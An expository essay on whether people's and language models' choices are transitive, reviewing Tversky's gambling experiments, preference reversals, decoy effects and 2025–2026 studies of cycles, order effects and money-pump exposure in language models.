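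A ranking mixture still limits what she can do. If she ranks a above b 90% of the time and b above c 90% of the time, both must hold at least 80% of the time, and whenever both hold she also ranks a above c. So she must pick a over c at least 80% of the time. In general,

$$p(ab) + p(bc) - p(ac) \le 1$$

With up to five options, some ranking mixture fits a person's choice probabilities exactly if they meet this triangle condition for every three options.

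The table compares five imaginary people.

| Person | p(ab) | p(bc) | p(ac) | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle sum (limit 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scores with noise | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.88 | Holds | 0.58 |
| The adviser | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | Fails | 1.00 |
| One ranking, uneven slips | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.75 | Holds | 1.15 |
| Alternates between two opposite cycles | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Holds | 0.50 |
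| Always follows one cycle | 1 | 1 | 0 | Fails | 2 |

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) points out that neither condition implies the other, then applies both to language models. The person with uneven slips, an example from *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024), always prefers a to b and b to c, but makes a mistake 5% of the time on each of those pairs and 25% of the time between a and c. Her choices break the triangle condition even though her preferences are transitive. The person who switches between opposite cycles passes both tests without ever having transitive preferences.

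### Tversky's gamblers

Tversky looked for people using a sensible shortcut that can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose an employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable, so he picks the applicant with the higher IQ score only if the scores differ by more than 3 points, and otherwise picks the more experienced one. Applicant b scores 2 points higher than a, and c scores 2 points higher than b, but a has the most experience and c the least. The employer picks a over b and b over c on experience, but c over a on intelligence.

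In the main experiment, Tversky used five gambles. Gamble a offered a 7/24 chance of $5.00. In each later gamble the chance of winning was 1/24 higher and the prize 25 cents lower, ending with gamble e, an 11/24 chance of $4.00. The expected value rose from $1.46 for a to $1.83 for e. He showed the chances as sectors of a disc, without numbers, so neighbouring gambles were hard to tell apart by their odds. He expected some people to choose the bigger prize when comparing neighbours and the better odds when comparing a with e.

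Tversky invited 18 Harvard undergraduates to a preliminary session and kept the eight who chose in roughly this way. They came back for five weekly sessions and faced each pair 20 times in all. One of them picked a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15% of the time. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them significantly by Tversky's test. One student described the shortcut almost exactly in his interview. When Tversky asked whether it might lead to cycles, the student said he didn't think so, but wasn't sure.

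A second experiment used pairs of college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky again selected his subjects, keeping 15 out of 36, and found cycles in 31% of the sets of three. He would have expected 20% if weak stochastic transitivity held.

The selection makes the experiments a poor guide to how common cycles are, but it doesn't undermine his own conclusion, because he wanted to know whether reliable cycles can occur at all. The pattern also depended on the spacing of the gambles. In a single session with 36 other students, 13 fitted the pattern with the original gambles, but only 6 did when he doubled the steps in probability.

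### The case for transitive people

In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed that Tversky had used the wrong distribution for his significance test. With the right one, only one of his subjects significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity. As the adviser's example shows, even a significant violation wouldn't prove that a person has cyclic preferences, so Regenwetter and colleagues tested Tversky's data against the ranking mixture instead. Six of the eight subjects had choice frequencies outside the mixture's limits, but only one was so far outside that chance was an unlikely explanation.

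They also reanalysed 107 data sets that pooled the choices of many people and found four significant violations, about as many as chance would produce. Then they ran their own version of Tversky's experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student chose 20 times between each pair of gambles in three sets: Tversky's gambles in 2007 dollars, cash gambles with equal expected values, and gambles for prizes such as films and coffee. Of the 54 data sets, 23 fitted a ranking mixture perfectly. Only one student violated it significantly, in both cash sets.

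These results refute the idea that most people have strong, stable cycles over gambles like Tversky's. They don't prove that people are transitive, since some intransitive patterns also satisfy the triangle condition, and Regenwetter and colleagues concede that a mixture of intransitive preferences might fit the same data. Pooled data are especially weak evidence, because if half a population had one cycle and half had the opposite cycle, the pooled choices would look like coin tosses and pass the test. The new experiment is better evidence because it looks at individuals. In simulations where the true choice probabilities were drawn at random from outside the ranking mixture model, its test rejected the model 77% of the time on average, but it could still easily miss a mild cycle.

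Forcing people to choose can also produce cycles that don't reflect their preferences. Someone who is indifferent between two gambles, or can't compare them, still has to pick one, so she picks each about half the time. In a small sample of such choices, her majority choices can easily form a cycle. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore recommend letting people say that they have no preference.

Attempts to repeat Tversky's experiment have had mixed results. According to *Risky decision making* (2016), several recent studies failed to reproduce his pattern. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, reviewed six replications and found that many individuals violated weak stochastic transitivity in the way his theory predicts. The results differ partly because the standards of proof differ. A person like the adviser would count as a violator by Ranyard and Taylor's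 measure.

### Cycles that come back

Better evidence for cycles comes from experiments that look for them in other places. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, started from a mathematical puzzle about three independent investments:

- A pays $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million otherwise.
- B pays $3 million for certain.
- C pays $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million otherwise.

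In one puzzle, option A does better than B with probability 2/3, B does better than C with probability 2/3, and C does better than A with probability 5/9. A broker who earns a bonus for picking the better performer of two should therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. His preferences over bonuses aren't cyclic, though, because his chance of a bonus from picking A depends on whether the alternative is B or C. The puzzle was useful mainly as a guide to designing lotteries for people who get no such bonus.

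Butler and Pogrebna built 11 sets of three lotteries and gave them to 100 students, who made every choice twice. One set was a control, designed like the lotteries in earlier research. The students were to play one of their choices for real money. In the other ten sets, they completed a cycle 26.5% of the time. This figure is unimpressive by itself, since coin tossing would give 25%. But the rate varied greatly from set to set, from 6% in the control to 59% in the set that produced the most cycles:

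| Lottery | Three equally likely prizes |
|---|---|
| x | £15, £15, £3 |
| y | £10, £10, £10 |
| z | £27, £5, £5 |

Students chose y over x about 72% of the time, z over y 65% of the time, and x over z 73% of the time. In this set, 31 students made the same three choices both times, and 26 of them repeated a cycle. Carelessness would not have made them repeat their choices. Students whose choices changed less between the two rounds also completed more cycles across the ten sets, averaging 6.2 out of a possible 20, compared with 4.6 for the less consistent students.

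The figure of 59% is hard to explain with transitive rankings. If people draw a new ranking for each choice, as the adviser in effect does, they complete a cycle at most a third of the time. If they also make independent slips, more on some pairs than on others, the maximum rises only to a half, as long as nobody slips more than half the time on any pair. With 100 students, 59% isn't far above that limit, but the repeated cycles are further evidence against transitive rankings. According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, the psychologist Michael Birnbaum has argued that changing rankings and errors together can account for these choices. That explanation works better for the sets with fewer cycles.

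Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use response times to distinguish errors from preferences. People tend to decide faster and make fewer mistakes when they strongly prefer one option. If cycles came from noise, at least one choice in a cycle should usually be slow. In one existing data set, people's majority choices violated weak stochastic transitivity in about 21% of the possible cycles, and in 54% of those violations every choice was faster than the person's median. In another data set, the figures were 15% and 90%.

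Under their stricter formal test, a person counts as preferring x to y if, for every time limit, she picks x within the limit at least as often as she picks y. The adviser's case shows why this helps. Suppose that each day the second-nearest meeting place is one block farther than the nearest, and the third is two blocks farther. She picks a over b on two days out of three, but only to save one block each time. On the remaining day she picks b over a to save two blocks. That choice is easier, so she should make it faster, and within a short enough time limit she picks b more often than a. She therefore doesn't count as preferring a to b, so the test doesn't show a cycle.

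Both data sets still contain a substantial number of cycles by this test. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that no model of noisy transitive choice can explain them, which holds if people choose faster when their preferences are stronger and if errors don't favour one option on average. Someone who answers quickly out of habit could satisfy the test without a strong preference. Still, because the method doesn't assume any particular pattern of errors, its results are the best reason to think that some people's preferences really are cyclic.

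The cycles they found most often run the opposite way from the ones Tversky predicted. People accept a series of small cuts in the prize for small improvements in the odds, and then accept much worse odds for a much bigger prize. Tversky's gamblers took the bigger prize at each small step and the better odds in the large comparison. In both cases, people accept small trades that they would refuse if offered all at once. Tversky's everyday example is a man who goes to buy the simplest model of a car for $2,089. He agrees to power steering, a radio, power brakes and other extras because each adds little to the price, and the car ends up costing $2,593. Then he decides that he would rather have the simple model.

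Much of the apparent intransitivity in the experiments is just variation in each person's choices, and a transitive model of a person works well for most choices. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites recent evidence that people's moral judgments are also transitive when the tests allow for variation. But some people have persistent cycles, mainly when options differ in more than one respect and none is clearly the best. We don't know how common these cycles are outside the laboratory, because the researchers who found them usually chose the options to produce them.

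### Prices, choices and decoys

Context dependence is easier to demonstrate. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to choose between a bet with a high chance of a modest prize and a bet with a low chance of a large one. One of their pairs was:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1;
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The two bets have almost the same expected value, $3.95 and $3.94. Many people chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the risky one. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 subjects priced the risky bet higher every time they chose the safe one. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino in 1973.

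The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the psychologists had been careless about incentives, and they tried to eliminate the effect. In their 1979 experiment, people who chose the safe bet priced the risky one higher 56% of the time when nothing was at stake and 70% of the time when they played for real money. The opposite reversal was much rarer, so random error is a poor explanation.

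A reversal looks like a cycle but may not be one. Suppose someone prefers the safe bet to the risky one, but says that the safe bet is worth $4 to her and the risky one $6. If the prices reflect her preferences, she likes the risky bet as much as $6, $6 more than $4, $4 as much as the safe bet, and the safe bet more than the risky one. But she may just choose and price bets in different ways. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested this in 1990 by also asking people to choose between each bet and a fixed sum of money. They attributed only about a tenth of the reversals to cycles. In about two thirds of the reversals, people had priced the risky bet higher than their own choices between that bet and cash would justify. This fits the result from Butler and Pogrebna's control, a set of lotteries like the ones in this research, which produced cycles only 6% of the time.

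So most reversals show context dependence without cyclic preferences, though they can cost people just as much money. A trader could sell someone the risky bet at her price, let her swap it for the safe bet she prefers, and buy that back for less. Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu did this to their subjects in a 1990 experiment, and the reversals largely disappeared after a few rounds. People can evidently learn to avoid a particular money pump, but few everyday decisions give such quick and obvious feedback.

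The decoy effect is another form of context dependence. Suppose a shopper is torn between a cheap beer of middling quality and a better, more expensive one. The shop adds a third beer that costs as much as the better one but isn't quite as good. Nobody should buy it, but it may make the better beer look more attractive. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported this effect in 1982 with cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, television sets and film. On average, adding a decoy increased the share of people who chose the option it resembled.

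Neither model of inconsistent choice can explain this. On a fixed scale, a beer's score doesn't depend on what else is on the shelf. A mixture of rankings can't explain it either, because any ranking that puts the better beer first among three also puts it above the cheap one when there are only two. Adding a third beer can therefore only reduce the better beer's sales or leave them unchanged.

The decoy effect has a weaker replication record than preference reversals. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found that it tended to disappear when people saw pictures of the options or tried them, instead of reading numbers. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported the same year that only 11 of their 91 attempts produced a reliable effect. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that a decoy works only if people notice that it is inferior and don't already have a firm preference between the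 other two options. These conditions are sensible, but many ordinary purchases don't meet them. In 2021 Andras Trendl, Neil Stewart and Timothy Mullett tried decoys with films and found no effect.

An added option can affect choices without being a decoy of this kind. In Butler and Pogrebna's set with the most cycles, students chose y, a guaranteed £10, over z only 35.5% of the time. If each student was following some ranking, y should have come first no more often than that when x was also available, but it came first 48.5% of the time. In 97 of the 129 cases where a student chose z over y, the student ranked y above z once x was added. Butler and Pogrebna suggest that people look mostly at the big prize when they compare z with a guaranteed sum, and pay more attention to the odds when they compare all three lotteries.

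### What people think of the axioms

Whether these departures are mistakes depends partly on what people think when somebody points them out. Most of Tversky's subjects said that people are transitive and ought to be. Some asked to see his records. One saw his own cycle and said "I must have made a mistake somewhere", but called the shortcut a reasonable way to choose once Tversky explained it. Tversky had some sympathy with that view. A shortcut that saves effort may serve people well as long as nobody designs the options to exploit it.

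People have been less willing to defer to the independence axiom. In 1974 Slovic and Tversky gave 29 students the Allais and Ellsberg problems, then showed each of them an argument against the position they had taken. Most kept their original answers, and the group as a whole didn't move towards the axiom. It's difficult to dismiss their choices as slips, because they had read the opposing argument and had a chance to reconsider. A defender of expected utility could still say that they hadn't understood it.

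Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck reached a more favourable conclusion in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). They first asked people which rules they wanted their choices to follow, including transitivity, independence and the rule that an extra option shouldn't change the ranking of the others. The answers could affect people's pay, because the experimenters might apply a chosen rule on their behalf. Large majorities chose the standard axioms, and far fewer chose control rules that required the opposite. People then chose between lotteries, and Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them where their choices conflicted with rules they had endorsed. Participants could change the choices, give up the rule, or leave the conflict alone. Many changed their choices to fit the rule, and fewer gave up the rule.

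Slovic and Tversky's students had already committed to a choice when they read the case against it, while Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects had already committed to a rule. If people like to be consistent with whatever they said first, each procedure favours the result it produced. Abstract rules also tend to sound reasonable until people see what they require, and some of Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects left their choices in conflict with the rule even after seeing the conflict.

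The evidence that people see their own violations as mistakes is therefore stronger for cycles than for the Allais choices. An adviser who points out a cycle is usually helping someone do what she already thinks she should, but if he corrects her aversion to risk, he may be replacing her values with his own.

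## Do language models rank options consistently?

Language models are in some ways easier to test than people. Researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times in separate conversations, so its earlier answers don't affect later ones. A model builds its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for each possible next token and then drawing one. With some models, researchers can read the probability of each answer directly instead of drawing answers. In these experiments, a model "prefers" an option only in the sense that it picks that option more often.

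Some studies find that a language model's choices roughly fit a single ranking. Others find several rankings in one model, or choices that don't fit any set of rankings. Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers pooled the answers and how strict their tests were.

### Early signs of coherence

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted one utility scale to the choices that language models made between pairs of options. They used a Thurstonian model, a kind of single-scale noise model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. In its general form, each option has an average value $\mu$ and a normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$, so that

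$$p(ab) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. According to the economist Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models largely satisfy the expected-utility axioms but sometimes have unappealing goals. A good fit is real evidence of order, but it depends on the options. If most pairs are easy, one scale will predict most choices even if the close calls run in circles.

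Song and colleagues looked for cycles directly, using gambles from Tversky's experiments and a later study of human choice. They tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. Five were base models, trained only to continue text, and five were chat or instruct versions, trained further to respond to users. The gambles came in five sets of five, and each model chose between every pair within each set. Each pair appeared in both orders, in six formats and with ten random seeds, for a total of 60,000 choices across the ten models. The researchers limited each answer to one token because some base models had produced rambling text instead of a choice.

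For each model, set and format, Song and colleagues compared two accounts of transitive choice, weak stochastic transitivity and the ranking mixture, with a model that allowed any pattern of choices. Only 11 of the 600 comparisons gave substantial evidence against transitivity, and ten of these were failures of the ranking mixture. Seven of the 11 involved Llama 3 8B Instruct, and none involved a base model. Six of the 11 occurred when the prompt gave the chances as percentages and the prizes with a dollar sign.

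Song and colleagues suspect that the extra training made the chat and instruct models less consistent. But the base models may have passed without ranking the gambles at all. Song and colleagues combined the answers from both orders, so a model that always picked the first gamble would appear to pick each one half the time, as would a model that answered at random. Choice rates near 50% fit a ranking mixture well but are little evidence for or against weak stochastic transitivity. The base models' results consistently supported the ranking mixture, but random answers would too.

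### Reasoning before answering

Many newer models can write out their reasoning before answering. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several model families on the axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, with this "thinking" turned on and off. Each model's score was the share of its decisions that satisfied the axioms. Turning thinking on consistently raised the scores across families and sizes. Tak and colleagues conclude that models without it often fail even basic requirements of rationality, and they used only thinking models in the rest of their study.

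One of their other experiments suggests why thinking helps. They offered Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, a choice between a sure sum and a gamble. With thinking on, it switched to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value overtook the sure sum. A model that works out expected values and picks the larger one will rank options transitively. Jokes and moral dilemmas have no such formula, so reasoning may help less with them. Even with thinking on, Qwen3-4B made some strange choices about money. It required less compensation for longer delays, and it named lower prices for selling an object than for buying the same one.

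The test was also limited because Tak and colleagues always took the most probable next token, so each question had one fixed answer. They could check whether answers to different questions were consistent with each other, but not whether a model slightly favored an option or was nearly certain of it.

The written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to the choice, either. In one example, Qwen3-8B had to choose between $20 (option A) and $30 (option B). It reasoned at length that an AI can't receive money and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", but then answered B. Tak and colleagues also found that they could modestly lower the axiom scores by telling a model to act out an emotion, or by altering its internal activity to produce the same effect. Stronger interventions lowered the scores more. When they told Qwen3-4B to act afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the gamble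 was.

### Several rankings in one model

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested whether random error around a single scale could explain the inconsistencies. The study used seven open-weight models (anyone can download their parameters) with 7 billion to 35 billion parameters. The four tasks were to pick the larger of two American cities, the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life, the funnier joke, and the person a runaway car should hit. Each task had 50 items. The models compared every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four wordings of the instructions, and the options were labelled with random letters.

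If every option has a fixed score and errors of the same kind, choices must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Chawla and colleagues sorted the items by how often each won, then measured the average shortfall over all triples $(i, j, k)$ in that order:

$$D = \text{average of } \max\big(\max(p_{ij}, p_{jk}) - p_{ik},\; 0\big)$$

Some shortfall will arise by chance. To estimate how much, the researchers fitted a curve in which an item's chance of beating another rises with the difference between their average win rates. They then simulated 1,000 sets of choices from this curve and compared the simulated shortfalls with the observed one.

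The real shortfall was significantly larger than expected in nearly every case. This was still true when each wording and order was analyzed separately, so pooling the prompts can't fully explain it. The excess varied widely. It was only 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities, but 0.09, or about nine percentage points per triple, for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas. With so many repeated answers, even a small departure from the single-scale model is easy to detect.

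Chawla and colleagues' results rule out a single scale with equal noise, but not the general Thurstonian model, which lets the noise differ between options. Suppose a model knows that city a is slightly larger than city b but has only a vague idea of the size of city c. If its estimates have averages of 1.5, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 3, it will pick a over b almost every time, b over c 63% of the time, and a over c 69% of the time. These choices badly violate strong stochastic transitivity, yet they come from one fixed set of averages. Unequal noise can't explain the cycle found in OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, however. It tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

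Their own explanation is that a model contains several rankings. It has learned from the writing of millions of people with different values, and from the feedback of many annotators, so its answers may resemble the votes of a divided parliament. In their model, each answer follows ranking $k$ with probability $\pi_k$:

$$p_{ij} = \sum_k \pi_k \left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1 - \alpha_k)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_{ik} - \theta_{jk})}}\right]$$

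Here $\theta_{ik}$ is the score of item $i$ on ranking $k$, and $\alpha_k$ is the chance that the language model picks between two options at random. They allowed up to five rankings and computed an effective number of rankings from their weights, so that two equally common rankings count as 2 and a rare third one adds only a fraction.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
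| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5* | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 1.1 |

(An asterisk marks a fit in which the estimation procedure did not settle properly.)

The rankings can be meaningful on the moral dilemmas. Gemma 4 31B followed a single ranking that favored saving children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. When Chawla and colleagues fitted their model to human volunteers' choices, a similar ranking accounted for 59% of the choices, and one that favored saving doctors and executives accounted for another 26%.

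On factual questions, the extra rankings look more like confusion. Denver is the 19th largest American city, but DeepSeek-R1 14B placed it third of the 50 in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. The model writes out its reasoning before answering, so reasoning alone does not give a model a single stable ranking.

To check that the extra rankings weren't just fitting noise, Chawla and colleagues hid all the answers for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the model to the rest, and predicted the hidden answers. They repeated this for each fifth. The mixture predicted at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas.

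This is good evidence that one scale with equal noise leaves something out, but weaker evidence that the missing part is multiple rankings. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit gave nearly all the weight to one ranking even though the choices had failed the single-scale test, so something else must explain those failures. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated errors could look like multiple rankings, and that they have no independent evidence that the rankings they inferred are real. They also fitted the mixture to answers pooled across wordings and orders. If a model's choices depended on which option came first, the fit could produce two rankings where there is only one ranking and a strong effect of order.

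### Sixty sets of moral choices

Order effects of this kind were common in the moral choices Wasson and colleagues studied. They used short descriptions of wrongdoing, each violating one of seven moral principles: fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty, sanctity, and care for people's physical and emotional well-being. A model might have to say whether it is worse for a woman to throw her cat across the room or for an employee to joke with competitors about his company's bad year. The six blocks of seven descriptions ranged from most to least severe, and each block gave 21 pairs.

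Wasson and colleagues showed five models every pair of options in both orders, which produced 60 sets of choices. They turned reasoning off, told the models to answer "1" or "2", and read the probabilities of those two tokens. They tested each set in three ways. A set fitted one ranking if the model chose the higher-ranked option with a probability of at least 0.5 on every pair, and fitted it decisively if that probability was always at least 0.9. A set passed the third test if some mixture of rankings reproduced all 21 probabilities. The table shows how many of each model's 12 sets passed each test.

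| Model | One ranking | One ranking, decisively | Ranking mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All (of 60) | 36 | 8 | 13 |

Thirty-six passes out of 60 is far more than chance would produce. Only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 possible patterns of majority choice among seven options are transitive, so a model that answered at random would pass about once in 400 attempts. These models clearly respond to the descriptions, but rarely decisively, and the two orders often lead to different results.

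In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order changed the ranking or changed which triples of principles broke transitivity. Swapping two neighbouring principles was enough to count as a change. GPT-5.2's rankings for the first block differ only in whether authority or sanctity comes fifth. Other changes were much larger. In its fifth block, Gemini treated the violation of physical care as the worst of the seven in one order and as the least bad in the other. Each set of answers passed the test for a single ranking, but the two rankings were almost exact opposites. A model can therefore be transitive in every test and still give no stable answer about what is worse.

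Wasson and colleagues argue that a model whose choices fit no ranking can't be weighing moral values against one another. But if different considerations matter in different comparisons, as Temkin thinks, careful weighing could produce cyclic preferences. A moral ranking that depends on which description comes first is much harder to defend.

### How averaging creates consistency

Researchers often average a model's answers across questions and orders before they look for a pattern. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets of choices, four of the five models passed both the single-ranking test and the ranking-mixture test, though none did so decisively. All four ranked violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad, as most people do. Gemini passed the ranking-mixture test on its averaged choices, although it had failed on all 12 separate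 sets.

This happens because the average of any two patterns that fit a ranking mixture also fits a ranking mixture. Averaging can therefore turn failures into a pass, but can never turn a collection of passes into a failure. The single-ranking test has no such one-way bias, and averaging can even produce a cycle from two consistent sets. Wasson and colleagues give this example:

| | p(ab) | p(bc) | p(ac) | Majority choices |
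|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | a, then b, then c |
| Second set | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.00 | b, then c, then a |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.45 | a over b, b over c, c over a |

Averaging across the two orders helps show which option a model favours overall, because it cancels a tendency to pick the first option. But it doesn't show that the model follows the averaged ranking in each conversation. Wasson and colleagues report that the averaged rankings matched none of the separate sets. This is true of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but GPT-5.2 gave exactly its averaged ranking in both orders of the fourth block, so averaging partly recovered a pattern already present in its separate rankings.

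The models may have agreed because they responded to how bad the particular acts were, rather than to which principle the acts violated. Human raters had judged the physical-care violations more severe than the loyalty violations in every block.

### Can both 2026 results be right?

Chawla and colleagues explain models' choices by a mixture of rankings, but 47 of Wasson and colleagues' 60 sets fit no such mixture. In Chawla and colleagues' formula, each ranking with its random error is equivalent to a mixture of strict rankings, and a coin toss is equivalent to drawing from all possible rankings with equal chances. Every pattern the formula can produce therefore passes Wasson and colleagues' ranking-mixture test, so the formula can't exactly reproduce any of the 47 sets that failed.

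But a mixture of rankings might come very close. Suppose a model picks a over b with probability 0.99, b over c with probability 0.99, and a over c with probability 0.97. It clearly ranks a first and c last. Yet 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.97 is 1.01, just above the limit of 1, so no mixture of rankings fits exactly. Changing each probability by about a third of a percentage point would be enough to meet the limit, so a mixture would still predict the model's choices almost perfectly.

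This can happen to quite consistent models. In the fourth block, GPT-5.2 gave the same ranking in both orders, with a probability of at least 0.9 on every pair, but passed the ranking-mixture test in only one of them. Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities directly, so they had no sampling error. They don't report how far the failed sets were from passing. Chawla and colleagues never tested whether their data broke the limits of a ranking mixture. They compared an account with several rankings to an account with one, and the first can predict better even if neither is exactly right.

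The two studies also differed in what they measured and which models they tested. Wasson and colleagues used the probability of the first token, before any reasoning. Chawla and colleagues counted final answers, which for some models came after a long chain of reasoning that varied from one attempt to the next. A model might emphasise a different consideration in each chain and then choose firmly, and a mixture of rankings would then be a natural way to describe its choices. Chawla and colleagues used fairly small open-weight models, while most of Wasson and colleagues' models were large commercial systems with reasoning turned off. Neither study shows how a large model behaves when it reasons about moral choices.

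Whether a model's choices fit a ranking mixture can also depend on its temperature, a setting that makes its draws more or less random and that users of many models can change. Suppose a model picks a over b 70% of the time, b over c 70%, and a over c 50%. The triangle sum is 0.9, so its choices fit a ranking mixture. Halving the temperature raises the first two figures to about 84% and leaves the third at 50%. The sum is now 1.19, and no ranking mixture fits, although the majority choices are the same. Wasson and colleagues used a temperature of 1 wherever they sent questions to a company's servers, and Chawla and colleagues used each model's default. The finding that 36 sets fit one ranking is therefore more robust than the finding that 13 fit a ranking mixture.

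A better comparison would give the same models the same options, with reasoning on and off, and analyse each presentation order separately. Researchers could then measure how far each set of choices lies from the nearest mixture of rankings, instead of only counting failures. They could also hold out the choices on some pairs and test whether a mixture of rankings predicts them better than alternatives, including unequal noise, a strong effect of order, and a model that allows real cycles. If the mixture predicted best and the distances were small, Chawla and colleagues' account would be a good approximation, and most of the 47 failures would be minor. If a model with cycles predicted best within a single order and wording, that would be the strongest evidence so far that some language models have cyclic preferences.

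Prediction alone may not show whether the separate rankings exist. Each answer comes from its own conversation, so researchers never see the same draw of a ranking applied to several pairs. They could ask about three pairs in one conversation, but the model might then choose consistently just because it can see its earlier answers. Chawla and colleagues suggest looking for the rankings in the models' written reasoning or internal activity. Researchers could also fix the role a model plays, as Andrews recommends for consistency tests in general, and check whether its choices are transitive within each role. If a model ranked options one way as a doctor and another way as an accountant, the rankings would at least correspond to something researchers can control.

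### Money pumps against models

Inconsistent choices can also make a model exploitable. Andrews, Chadwick and colleagues (2025) observed that language models' intransitive preferences can be used directly to construct money pumps, and their incoherent probabilities to construct Dutch books. How much a model would lose in practice depends on which trades people offer it, whether it remembers earlier ones, and how firmly it chooses.

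A model that chooses at random from several rankings can lose money even if every ranking is transitive. Suppose it picks a over b in 70% of fresh conversations, and a one-cent fee doesn't change that rate. If the model holds a, a trader can keep offering to swap it for b for one cent until the model accepts, then keep offering to swap back for another cent. Completing both trades takes about five offers on average and leaves the model with a again, but two cents poorer. This isn't a classic money pump, because the model's ranking changes between offers.

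If the model picked a over b 99% of the time, the same round trip would take about 100 offers. Decisive choices therefore protect against this trader better than transitivity does, but only 8 of Wasson and colleagues' 60 sets were decisive. Giving the model a record of past trades would also help, because having just paid to give up a is a reason not to pay to get it back.

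## Do irrelevant details change what language models choose and believe?

A language model can fall short of the ideal without having cyclic preferences if details that an ideal agent would ignore change its choices or forecasts. It might pick whichever fund a user lists first, or raise its forecast for a share price because the user mentions that his phone battery is at 70%.

### Reading preferences from scores

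Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models on choices between investment portfolios. Each prompt gave the expected return and standard deviation (how widely returns vary) of two portfolios. The models had to answer "A" or "B" without reasoning first.

Before a language model produces a token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If the scores for the two answers are $u_A$ and $u_B$, the odds of A against B are

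$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \exp\left(\frac{u_A - u_B}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature. At a temperature of 1, which Buchanan and Foster used, a gap of 1 between the scores makes A about 2.7 times as likely as B. This is the single-scale noise model with a logistic curve, so they treat the scores as utilities. Psychologists have to estimate a person's scores from her choices, but Buchanan and Foster could read the scores directly in seven open-weight models. For the five commercial models, they mostly estimated choice rates from repeated answers.

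The formula fits any pair of probabilities from a single prompt, so a good fit is not evidence of stable preferences. Testing for stability requires checking whether the scores from different prompts agree. To separate preference from the effect of order, Buchanan and Foster showed each pair in both orders. Suppose the first answer leads by 1.5 when portfolio X comes first, and trails by 0.5 when portfolio Y comes first. Half the difference between 1.5 and −0.5 is the preference for X, which is 1, and half their sum is the advantage of coming first, which is 0.5.

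### Stable rankings, unstable strengths

The table shows three of their measures, each of which runs from 0 to 1.

| Model | Transitivity | Identical portfolios | Dominated third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.994 | 0.088 | 0.824 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 |
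| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.586 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
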